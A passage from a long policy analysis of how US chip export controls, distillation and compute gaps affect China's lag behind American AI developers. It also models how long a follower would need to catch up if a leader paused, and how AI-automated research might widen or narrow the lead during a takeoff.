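The argument that export controls keep China behind has three premises: more compute makes better models, the controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers can get, and nothing else makes up for the loss. If all three are true, the controls have lengthened China's lag. This conclusion is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told senators that the important question was where the competition would stand without the controls, not whether they had been perfect.

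Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* to answer people who thought the model had made the controls pointless. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He argued that if a new method halves these costs, companies spend the savings on a better model, so the demand for chips keeps rising.

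Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, both China and the United States would have such AI. If it could not, the United States and its allies would have it alone for a time, and might make their lead last. He said only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting the chips. His company competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips.

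### What the controls took away

The link between compute and capability is the best-supported premise. Mertens and colleagues traced most of the best models' performance to training compute, though they left out reasoning models.

Chinese developers also describe chips as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Both executives may exaggerate the shortage, because they want more chips and can blame it for a late or weak model. But they have little reason to invent a weakness that Chinese state media deny.

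The controls on chipmaking machines may have mattered even more than those on chips. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 if the United States had not pressed the Netherlands to block the sale, and that SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. With the controls in place, the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, compared with the roughly one million downgraded Nvidia chips that China legally imported in 2024.

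Chinese companies also have less money to spend. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that four American companies made at least $350 billion in capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion by China's main cloud providers. It also cites an estimate of $98 billion for the Chinese figure. China would therefore have had much less compute than the US even without the controls, though its companies might have spent more if they could have bought the chips they wanted.

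### A large compute gap and a short lag

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners "dominant" in semiconductors but only "at parity" with China in AI models. By the estimates in Luong, xAI used 33 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Yet Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the chip controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in Chinese models.

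A short lag is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems. The earlier formula gives a lag of only seven months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. Without controls, the lag might have been four months. The controls would then have lengthened it considerably, and Chinese models would still look close to the leader's.

National totals can also mislead, because no company has all of its country's chips. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what major American companies had. If he was right, R1 is weak evidence of what a developer can do with a tenth of the compute.

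Several other explanations could be true at once. The table gives a way to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles delayed the effect | The lag grows as old chips become outdated | It grew during 2025, then shrank in early 2026 |
| Smuggled and rented chips filled the gap | The lag grows soon after enforcement tightens | Companies have reported delays since November 2026 |
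| Distillation replaced some compute | The lag grows when American companies block it, even if the supply of chips is steady | Z.ai's next model was late before the November rule could have had much effect |
| Chinese methods are more efficient | Chinese models need less training compute than American ones of the same date and quality | Unclear, because American companies keep their training compute secret |
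| Tests miss the difference | The gap is wider on private tests and in the number of users a company can serve | Several private tests show a wider gap, and DeepSeek had to restrict access after R1 |

Stockpiled chips explain DeepSeek's early success better than they explain the models of 2026. DeepSeek's chips included H800s, which it probably bought before the United States banned their export to China in October 2023. Moonshot released Kimi K3 almost three years after that ban, so smuggled and rented chips are a more likely explanation for K3 than stockpiles. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute.

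Efficient methods certainly helped. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese laboratories had developed ways to use only part of a model for each token, store its numbers less precisely and reduce the computation needed to handle long texts. But these methods may not give them an advantage over American companies. Amodei estimated that training costs were falling about fourfold a year and that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly twofold worse than leading American models. On that trend, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, and he thought its actual cost was no lower than that.

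Distillation is partly a response to the controls. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Chinese organisations used American models' output to offset the chip restrictions (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Chan thinks distillation cannot fully explain China's progress, since Chinese laboratories also publish innovations that American researchers recognise.

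### Putting the effect in months

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. This is the closest thing to a published estimate of where China would be without the controls. The lag formula translates it into an extra one and a half months if training costs fall tenfold a year, or two months if they fall threefold. If the shortage has also made Chinese companies spend half as much on chips as they otherwise would, the total effect is three and a half to five months. The controls have therefore probably lengthened the lag, but by a few months at most on these assumptions.

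The estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends the scenario's forecast that China would trail by only three to six months through 2028. Many readers had thought this forecast underestimated China. AI Futures Project expected the United States to keep about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. It still predicted a short lag because it assumed China would pool its chips, giving a single national project 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20% for the leading American project.

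They also doubted that China could make up the difference with talent. In their model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in the number of excellent researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers must wait for compute to test their ideas. Having two to four times as much talent would therefore help China only a little. This conclusion depends on how tightly compute limits research, which they had to estimate.

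Anthropic expects a much larger effect from future policy. In May 2026, it said that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed off smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. It cites a study that found stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that robust enforcement would widen the compute gap in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold.

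By the same formula, doubling the gap adds two to three months. Ending distillation might add another three to seven. Together, these would increase a lag of four to six months to 9 to 16 months, which overlaps only the lower part of Anthropic's range. The formula assumes that both sides keep their relative compute for a long time, so the lag would take a while to grow that much. A longer lead would need some further advantage, and Anthropic expects one from the extra experiments that more compute allows.

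### What the controls may cost

Critics argue that the controls push China to make its own chips. According to Chan, Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. He thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer term. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have made limited progress toward their goals and have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance.

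Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 show how much this objection could matter. They compare American compute with all the compute available to Chinese companies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud companies.

| US policy | If Chinese chip production stays weak | If it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with rentals through American companies | 5-fold gap | 3-fold gap |
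| Robust enforcement | 17-fold gap | 5-fold gap |

If stricter enforcement is what makes Chinese production grow strongly, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and the United States has gained nothing by then. If Chinese production would be the same under both policies, stricter enforcement widens the gap.

Supporters reply that China was already trying to make its own chips. Anthropic notes that the main state programmes began years before the controls, and the restrictions on chipmaking machines directly limit how far those programmes can get. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* projected that China would not have a chip as good as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, until late 2027, and that by then Nvidia's best chip would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's.

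The timing of the controls' effect matters more than its size. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, or the late 2030s if it becomes robust. Production on either schedule would come too late to affect a race that ends in 2028, but it could decide a slower one. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) made a similar point in February, but also argued that AI progress had plateaued. That claim is now outdated, given Mythos Preview and the autumn's mathematical results.

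A shortage of compute may also have encouraged efficiency and open release. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, because its engineers were learning to use compute more efficiently. That would require the new methods to speed up progress more than the missing chips would have. American companies can also use any method that Chinese developers publish, and they have more compute to run it on.

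The controls' effect on open release is harder to establish. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the restrictions may have increased the value of models that people can run and adapt locally. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or turned to it out of necessity. Openness has spread Chinese models widely, and by March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. Luong warns that the United States could lose users and the power to set technical standards even if its own models remain better.

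The controls also affect influence through hardware. Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) lists diplomatic divisions among the controls' risks, because they give countries different levels of access to American chips. But AI Frontiers found that Huawei supplied very little AI computing abroad because it was short of chips. The only deal AI Frontiers found was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted the announcement.

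### Forecasts that the gap would widen

Amodei predicted in January 2025 that the controls would greatly widen the compute gap in the next generation of clusters. He also thought that several companies could match o1 only because training for reasoning was still new and cheap, and that this would soon change. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that DeepSeek's ability to stay near the frontier would depend on getting far more chips.

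The compute forecast has been accurate so far. The capability forecast looked right for about a year, as China's lag on the ECI grew to more than eight months by the end of 2025, but the lag had fallen to four or five months by July 2026. The three-to-six-month forecast in *Why America Wins* has been closer so far.

Amodei may also have underestimated smuggling. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide even ten billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to smuggle. If SemiAnalysis is right that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, smugglers have already moved roughly a million chips.

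The rule on rented chips that took effect in November 2026 provides a new test of whether the controls lengthen China's lag. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The Taiwanese site yam News (2026) adds that compute inside China cannot fill the gap and that Kimi K4 might be delayed until mid-2027. Both articles carry the same Reuters report, which relies on unnamed sources.

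If each major release is four months behind the frontier on its first day, the average lag is seven months when releases are six months apart and 10 months when they are 12 months apart. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce the difference.

Other companies report similar problems. Tencent has said its next model will be late, and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Even the state-run Global Times, in Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quoted analysts who accepted that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing. The article also cites a CNBC report that the gap with American models could widen through 2027.

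These delays will not measure the effect of the chip controls alone, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. A source told Reuters that those defences partly caused the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and that the chip rule could delay it further. Moonshot still has some access to both compute and models to distil. According to yam News, it has rented more compute in Europe and switched to distilling models from Google and Meta.

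## How long a developer that stopped would stay ahead

A follower that learns from the leader has less left to learn as it gets closer, so its progress may slow. A leader that stops may therefore stay ahead for longer than the follower's calendar lag suggests.

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at about four to eight months. It judged that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The group had spent most of a week on the post's proposals, called them tentative, and gave no calculation for either figure. Gan built a model around the two figures that can be used to work out what they imply.

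### Why a six-month lag could take a year to close

In the simplest version of the model, the follower gains capability in two ways:

follower's speed = *a* + *δG*

Here *a* is the number of points the follower gains each month from its own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the share of that gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. If it starts at *G*₀, then after *t* months it is:

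*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*) × e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*

The follower catches up when the gap reaches zero. Solving for that date gives the catch-up time:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*

The ratio *u* is the follower's rate of progress from the leader divided by its rate of progress from its own research, at the moment of the halt. If *u* is 4, the follower was gaining four points from the leader for every point from its own research.

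To compare *T* with the calendar lag, suppose the follower had been keeping pace until the halt. It was then moving at *a* + *δG*₀ points a month, so its lag was *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves a formula that depends only on *u*:

catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

A follower that learns nothing from the leader has a ratio of one, so it needs six months to make up a six-month lag. The more it depends on the leader, the higher the ratio. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, the ratio is two, which requires a *u* of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80%, of the follower's progress. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of the AI Futures Project's range, keeping the catch-up time at 12 months.

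| Calendar lag | Catch-up time / lag | *u* | Progress that comes from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

An invented gap of 100 points shows how the follower slows down in the six-month case.

| Months after the halt | Gap left | Points a month from own research | Points a month from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
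| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower takes twelve months to draw level, rather than the six it would have needed at its original speed of 16.7 points a month. After six months, it is still 31 points behind.

Gan's full model adds compute that doubles every six months and research that speeds up as the AI doing it improves. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field, a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. When the model is fitted to the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion, which supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

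### Slowing down without stopping

The leader never loses its lead as long as its speed, *ν*, is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. The gap then approaches (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*, which is zero or more. In the 100-point example, the leader could cut its speed by almost 80%, from 16.7 points a month to 3.4, and the follower would keep getting closer but never pass it.

The drawback of slowing down is that the lead would not last long if the leader later had to stop. At half speed, the gap in the example shrinks towards 37 points. A leader that stopped once the gap was close to that level would stay ahead for a little under seven months, compared with 12 months if it had stopped at the beginning.

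In the full model, a leader at full speed uses half its compute for capability research, but it needs only about 0.86% of its compute to keep its lead. At the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so the leader can match the follower's speed with less than 2% of the research compute it uses at full speed.

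| Leader's compute spent on capability research | Shortest catch-up time during the takeoff |
|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | 9.9 months |
| 5% | 4.5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.9 months |
| 0.85% | Zero, as the follower draws level just when the leader finishes, after 47 months |
| 0.5% | The follower overtakes after about 20 months |

The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its size. One rule Gan tested, a monthly ceiling on risk, slows the leader mainly late in the takeoff. Under this rule, the shortest catch-up time is only 1.5 months, because the follower can nearly catch up when both are already very capable.

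### Weakening the follower

A government could try to lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research (for instance, with chip controls) or by slowing diffusion (for instance, by protecting algorithms better). Gan compares three such changes in the full model, each starting from the same gap.

| Change | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
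| Follower's own research speed cut by 25% | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months |

Cutting diffusion comes out ahead partly because diffusion was halved, while the follower's own research was cut by only a quarter. Small, equal cuts give a fairer comparison. In the simple model, a 10% cut in the follower's research adds about a tenth of the calendar lag to the catch-up time, and a 10% cut in diffusion adds about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, each adds about 0.6 months. If the true lag is four months, cutting diffusion adds twice as much as cutting research, and if it is eight months, cutting research adds twice as much. Uncertainty about the lag is therefore enough to change which policy looks better.

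Gan leaves out the cost of these policies and whether they are feasible. The two policies can also work against each other, since Chinese organisations have used distillation to make up for the chips they lack.

The figures in the table also understate what a policy could do if the leader kept going for a while before it stopped. If a policy halved diffusion in the 100-point example while the leader continued at full speed, the follower's lag would grow from six months to about nine after a year and eventually approach 12. Twelve months is the bottom of the range that Anthropic forecasts if the United States also tightens its control of chips.

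### How much followers depend on the leader

The 12 months is an input to Gan's model, so its results are not evidence for that figure. No one has measured the 80% diffusion share either. It follows from the AI Futures Project's two judgments and the assumption that followers close a fixed share of the gap each month. With a six-month lag, the catch-up time would be 8.3 months if the diffusion share were 50%, and 6.7 months if it were 20%.

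*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues for a high share. The group claims that Chinese models have stayed a consistent few months behind since early 2025, and that repeated distillation explains this better than independent innovation does. The argument has some merit, since diffusion tends to stabilise the gap by giving a follower that falls further behind more to learn, which speeds it up. But a follower doing all its own research would also keep a constant lag if it happened to move at the leader's speed. The lag also hasn't been very steady, as it grew during 2025 and shrank in 2026.

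In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert argues that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to Moonshot's model. Moonshot says changes to the model's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. This is evidence against a large role for distillation, but followers also learn from the leader in other ways. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories save money by concentrating on catching up, while American ones pay to advance the frontier.

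Some of what followers learn doesn't come from the leader. Lambert traces one of Kimi K3's design features to a line of research that academics did much to develop. Such research would continue even if American companies stopped training new models, as would exchanges of ideas between Chinese laboratories. Gan's model can include these sources only as part of the follower's own research. If analysts mistake them for diffusion from the leader, they will overestimate how much a halt slows the follower.

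mtslive's *America First* asks whether the United States could slow the whole world's progress by slowing its own. Its answer depends on the same unknown share, and it describes its argument as speculation without much empirical grounding. It proposes that researchers start tracking how much of each foreign model depends on the public capabilities of American ones.

Trend lines offer a rough check on the 12-month figure. Besides the 11-month projection for Chinese models as a group, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on the ECI 8.6 months after its announcement and that Z.ai would do so after 8.8 months (both central estimates). These projections assume that past trends continue, with American companies still releasing better models to learn from. If diffusion matters a lot, catching up with a leader that had stopped at Mythos would take longer, so a year is plausible.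 But Mythos was an unusually large jump, and a leader that stopped after an ordinary release would have a smaller lead.

Theft is harder to fit into the model because it can close the gap almost at once. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a hostile state. It suggests that slowing capability work while rushing to improve security might even give the United States a larger lead at superhuman levels, because if a company races ahead with poor security, China may soon steal its best model.

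Gan applies the AI Futures Project's figures to the start of a takeoff, but the project was judging the situation in the summer of 2026, when Chinese developers could buy access to most of the best American models. By the start of a takeoff, leading companies may be keeping more of their models for internal use, or followers may have AI that makes their own research much faster.

### More compute leaves less time

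The 12-month figure applies to a follower whose own research is weak. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from the leader closes a six-month lag in only 4.4 months. It needs less than six months because it makes the same progress later, when both sides have more chips than the leader had at that stage.

An American company that stops alone is closer to the case where an equally equipped competitor is two months behind. By the same formula, that competitor would catch up in about 1.8 months. The estimate of a year applies only if every American company stops.

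China could also move towards this case by pooling its chips. In an earlier article, the AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute and expected a national Chinese project to have about 10%. Under Gan's square-root rule, a tenfold increase in compute makes the follower's own research about three times as fast. In the simple model, that would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about six. An American halt would give China a strong reason to try, although it would take time to connect the chips and combine the teams.

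Growth in compute can shorten the catch-up time even while neither side is doing capability research. Suppose both countries agree to pause, and the follower secretly restarts after a year. The capability gap is the same as on the first day of the pause, but compute has quadrupled, so the follower's own research runs twice as fast. The table shows how long it would then need to catch up with a leader that is still paused.

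| Follower's progress from diffusion at the start | Restart at once | Restart after 12 months | Restart after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| None, with half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| None, with equal compute | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

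The times fall more steeply towards the bottom of the table because extra chips speed up a follower's own research but don't change how much it can learn from a frozen leader. The length of the takeoff makes little difference. When Gan refitted the model to a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, the time in the first row still fell from 12 months to 5.8 over two years.

An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would therefore be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower could overtake in 8.6 months.

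A leader that pauses can be overtaken and still finish first. In one of Gan's runs, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower advances from the start. The follower passes the leader after 12 months, then moves slowly because it has nobody to learn from. The leader restarts at month 36 with 64 times its original compute and completes the takeoff in 3.6 months, before the follower does. Being overtaken temporarily would matter most if the follower could do something decisive with its better AI before then.

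All these results assume that companies and governments keep buying chips at the same rate during a pause. If they bought fewer because they could not use them to train better models, the follower's catch-up time would fall more slowly, but the leader would restart with less compute in reserve.

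## Whether AI that does AI research widens or closes the lead

Today's lags were measured when humans still did most AI research. In a takeoff, AI would do most of it, and progress could be much faster. If a follower is six months behind when AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader will make as much progress in the next six months as it would have made in five years at the old pace. How long the follower then takes to reach the leader's new level depends on when its own research speeds up.

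| When the follower's research also becomes ten times as fast | Time it then needs to reach the leader's new level |
|---|---|
| Never | 5 years |
| Six months after the leader's, when it reaches the same capability | 6 months |
| On the same day as the leader's | About 18 days |

In the middle case, the lag is still six months, but six months now brings five years of progress at the old pace. Most disagreement about takeoff and the lead is over which of these cases is closest to the truth.

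### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

The argument that the lead will widen depends first on the leader automating research before its rivals. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a developer could soon afterwards run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. The second premise is that each improvement makes those AI researchers better at finding the next one. If followers go through the same acceleration only later, a fixed lag in months becomes a growing gap in capability. The last premise is that a large enough gap gives the leader an advantage that its rivals cannot offset.

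Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, made a version of this argument in a 2019 essay for AI Impacts. He assumed that the transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a great power of the past few centuries could have conquered the world if it was 30 years ahead of everyone else. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be between about four months and three years, and he thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology.

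His essay also tried to explain how one project could stay ahead even when the rest of the world produces more ideas. In his simple model, each project can publish its ideas or hoard them. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the most hoarded ideas has the most in total, and it adds to its hoard fastest. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as research. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

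Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A leader with 100 ideas that its rival lacks is a year ahead if the rival gains 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead if the rival speeds up to 1,000 a year.

He compared projects that hoard all their ideas to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows slightly, while the lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

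Kokotajlo concluded that general progress shortens leads automatically, and that a leader would need strong advantages of its own to overcome this. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The 90% in his example was an assumption. As companies publish less, more of their progress may come from ideas their rivals don't have.

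### Comparing the lead with the length of a takeoff

As Bostrom pointed out, the value of a lead depends on how long the takeoff lasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a takeoff in which AI first automates all of a company's coding. AI then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, which completes the automation of AI research. After that, some simulated takeoffs reach superintelligence within months, while others stall until developers get more compute.

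Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three. The model's own estimates were 26% and 43%. His are higher mainly because the model leaves out AI that speeds up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His forecast leaves a 40% chance that superintelligence takes more than three years or never arrives.

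In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast by accounting for training time. A better algorithm improves the AI researchers only after the company has trained a new AI with it. One of the forecasters also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for bottlenecks that the forecasting model might miss.

All of these forecasts depend heavily on judgment. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR complained that changing one of the 33 could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other methods of estimating that date, and all three give similar results.

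How progress is spread over a takeoff matters as well as its length. Gan's illustrative takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, with the first half of the capability scale taking about 15 months and the second half about three. Progress speeds up because, with the same compute, AI at the top of the scale makes research ten times as fast as AI at the bottom does. Compute also grows during the takeoff, which nearly triples the speed of research further by the end.

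The table shows the results of Gan's equations over time, with both developers at full speed. The scale runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 100 at its end, and the figures are rounded.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 points | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 points | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 29 | 11 | 19 points | 5.7 months |
| 18 | 100 | 35 | 65 points | 4.9 months |

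The gap becomes 11 times as large while the lag falls by about a month.

The calendar lag also understates how long the follower will need to catch up. If the leader stays at 100 after reaching it, the follower reaches that level nine to ten months later, about twice that lag. The leader covered the last two-thirds of the scale in five months, but the follower takes longer because its research is much slower than the leader's, even at the same level of capability.

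These results depend on Gan's assumption that the follower closes about a tenth of the gap each month by learning from the leader, however fast the leader is moving. This assumption is close to Kokotajlo's view that leaks will not speed up as much as research. If AI also makes followers faster at copying, the leader will stay ahead for less time.

### Followers that use the leader's AI

A follower may not need to build its own AI researcher. Suppose a leader uses one model to develop a second, uses the second to develop a third, and then sells the third. A follower can use the third model to develop a fourth without having paid for the first two. Its research then speeds up almost as soon as the leader's does, a situation close to the 18-day case.

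The leader could prevent this by keeping its best models internal and selling weaker ones, or by limiting how much customers can use its models. It could also forbid customers to use its AI to develop competing models, but this might be hard to enforce because a rival's programming requests can look much like anyone else's. If the leader's public model is three months behind its internal one, a follower can do its research with AI that is three months behind the leader's, even if its own models are six months behind.

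The follower still could not run as many copies as the leader. By Gan's square-root rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute works about a third as fast with the same model. The leader may also be able to devote most of its chips to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

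Regulation could strengthen the follower's position. One proposal from the AI Futures Project would let American companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group expects companies would then release new models publicly before using them in their own research. A foreign developer exempt from the rule might therefore do research with newer American models than American researchers could use.

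Theft could also close the gap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects model weights and research advances to become more valuable to rivals and intelligence services as AI research is automated. During a takeoff, one theft could give a follower progress that would once have taken years. But if research becomes ten times as fast and thefts don't become more frequent, the leader also makes ten times as much progress between thefts.

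### Limits to acceleration

The leader's research may not speed up in proportion to its number of AI researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that doubling the number of researchers helps only if they can do different useful work at the same time. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also have to combine what they learned and avoid repeating one another's work.

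Trammell calls the tools for dividing and combining this work *parallelization technology*. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, progress can accelerate as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied which case applies.

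These limits would probably help followers. If extra AI researchers mostly repeat one another's work, a leader with ten times as many as its followers gains little advantage.

A shortage of compute for experiments has a more mixed effect. It slows the takeoff, which gives followers more time, but the developer with the most chips can still run the most experiments. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow because larger expansions take longer to build. Its projection adds a year to this lead time for every tenfold increase in a company's compute.

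The leader might also stall. The Institute for Progress suggests that AI could run short of useful data, or that skills learned on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. A follower could then catch up much as it would if the leader had chosen to stop. Catching up takes about a year in Gan's main case, so a leader that got past the obstacle in three months would still be ahead. If the obstacle were a shortage of compute, a follower with fewer chips might get stuck before it caught up.

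### How much AI has sped up research so far

The AI Futures Project collected several estimates of how much AI speeds up work at leading companies. A figure of 2× means people finish their work twice as fast.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | Coding, among 30 of the heaviest users | 1.25× (median) |
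| Anthropic staff survey on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Coding | 4× (geometric mean) |
| METR study | Coding | 1.04× to 1.2× |
| Ryan Greenblatt | All AI research labour | 1.7× |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Coding | 2× |

Anthropic's surveys record employees' own estimates, which the AI Futures Project thinks are probably too high. The two surveys cover different groups and use different averages, so the rise from 1.25× to 4× is only a rough guide to the trend. METR thinks its own figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo's 2× is his judgment based on the other evidence.

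Faster coding speeds up a research project by less than these figures suggest. If coding takes half of a project's time, coding four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed, because the other half would take as long as before.

AI has begun to do some of the other work too. The Institute for Progress describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. This is only one project, and the figures come from Anthropic.

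It is less clear that AI capabilities are improving faster as a result. Anthropic's benchmarks show faster growth since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Anthropic also did not attribute Mythos Preview's large gains to AI-driven research. The evidence suggests that AI was saving researchers substantial work by mid-2026, but it does not clearly show that this had sped up progress at the frontier.

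The measured lags show no sign of a widening lead either. China's lag on the ECI roughly halved between the end of 2025 and July 2026, while Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains from AI. This is weak evidence about a takeoff, because distillation and release timing also affected the lag, and the speed-up was still far below tenfold.

The speed-up from AI could become much larger within a few years. Kokotajlo expects the gain above 1× to double every five months and coding to be fully automated when the speed-up reaches about 20×. At that rate, going from 2× to 20× would take about 21 months. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress.

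### Which assumptions matter for which rival

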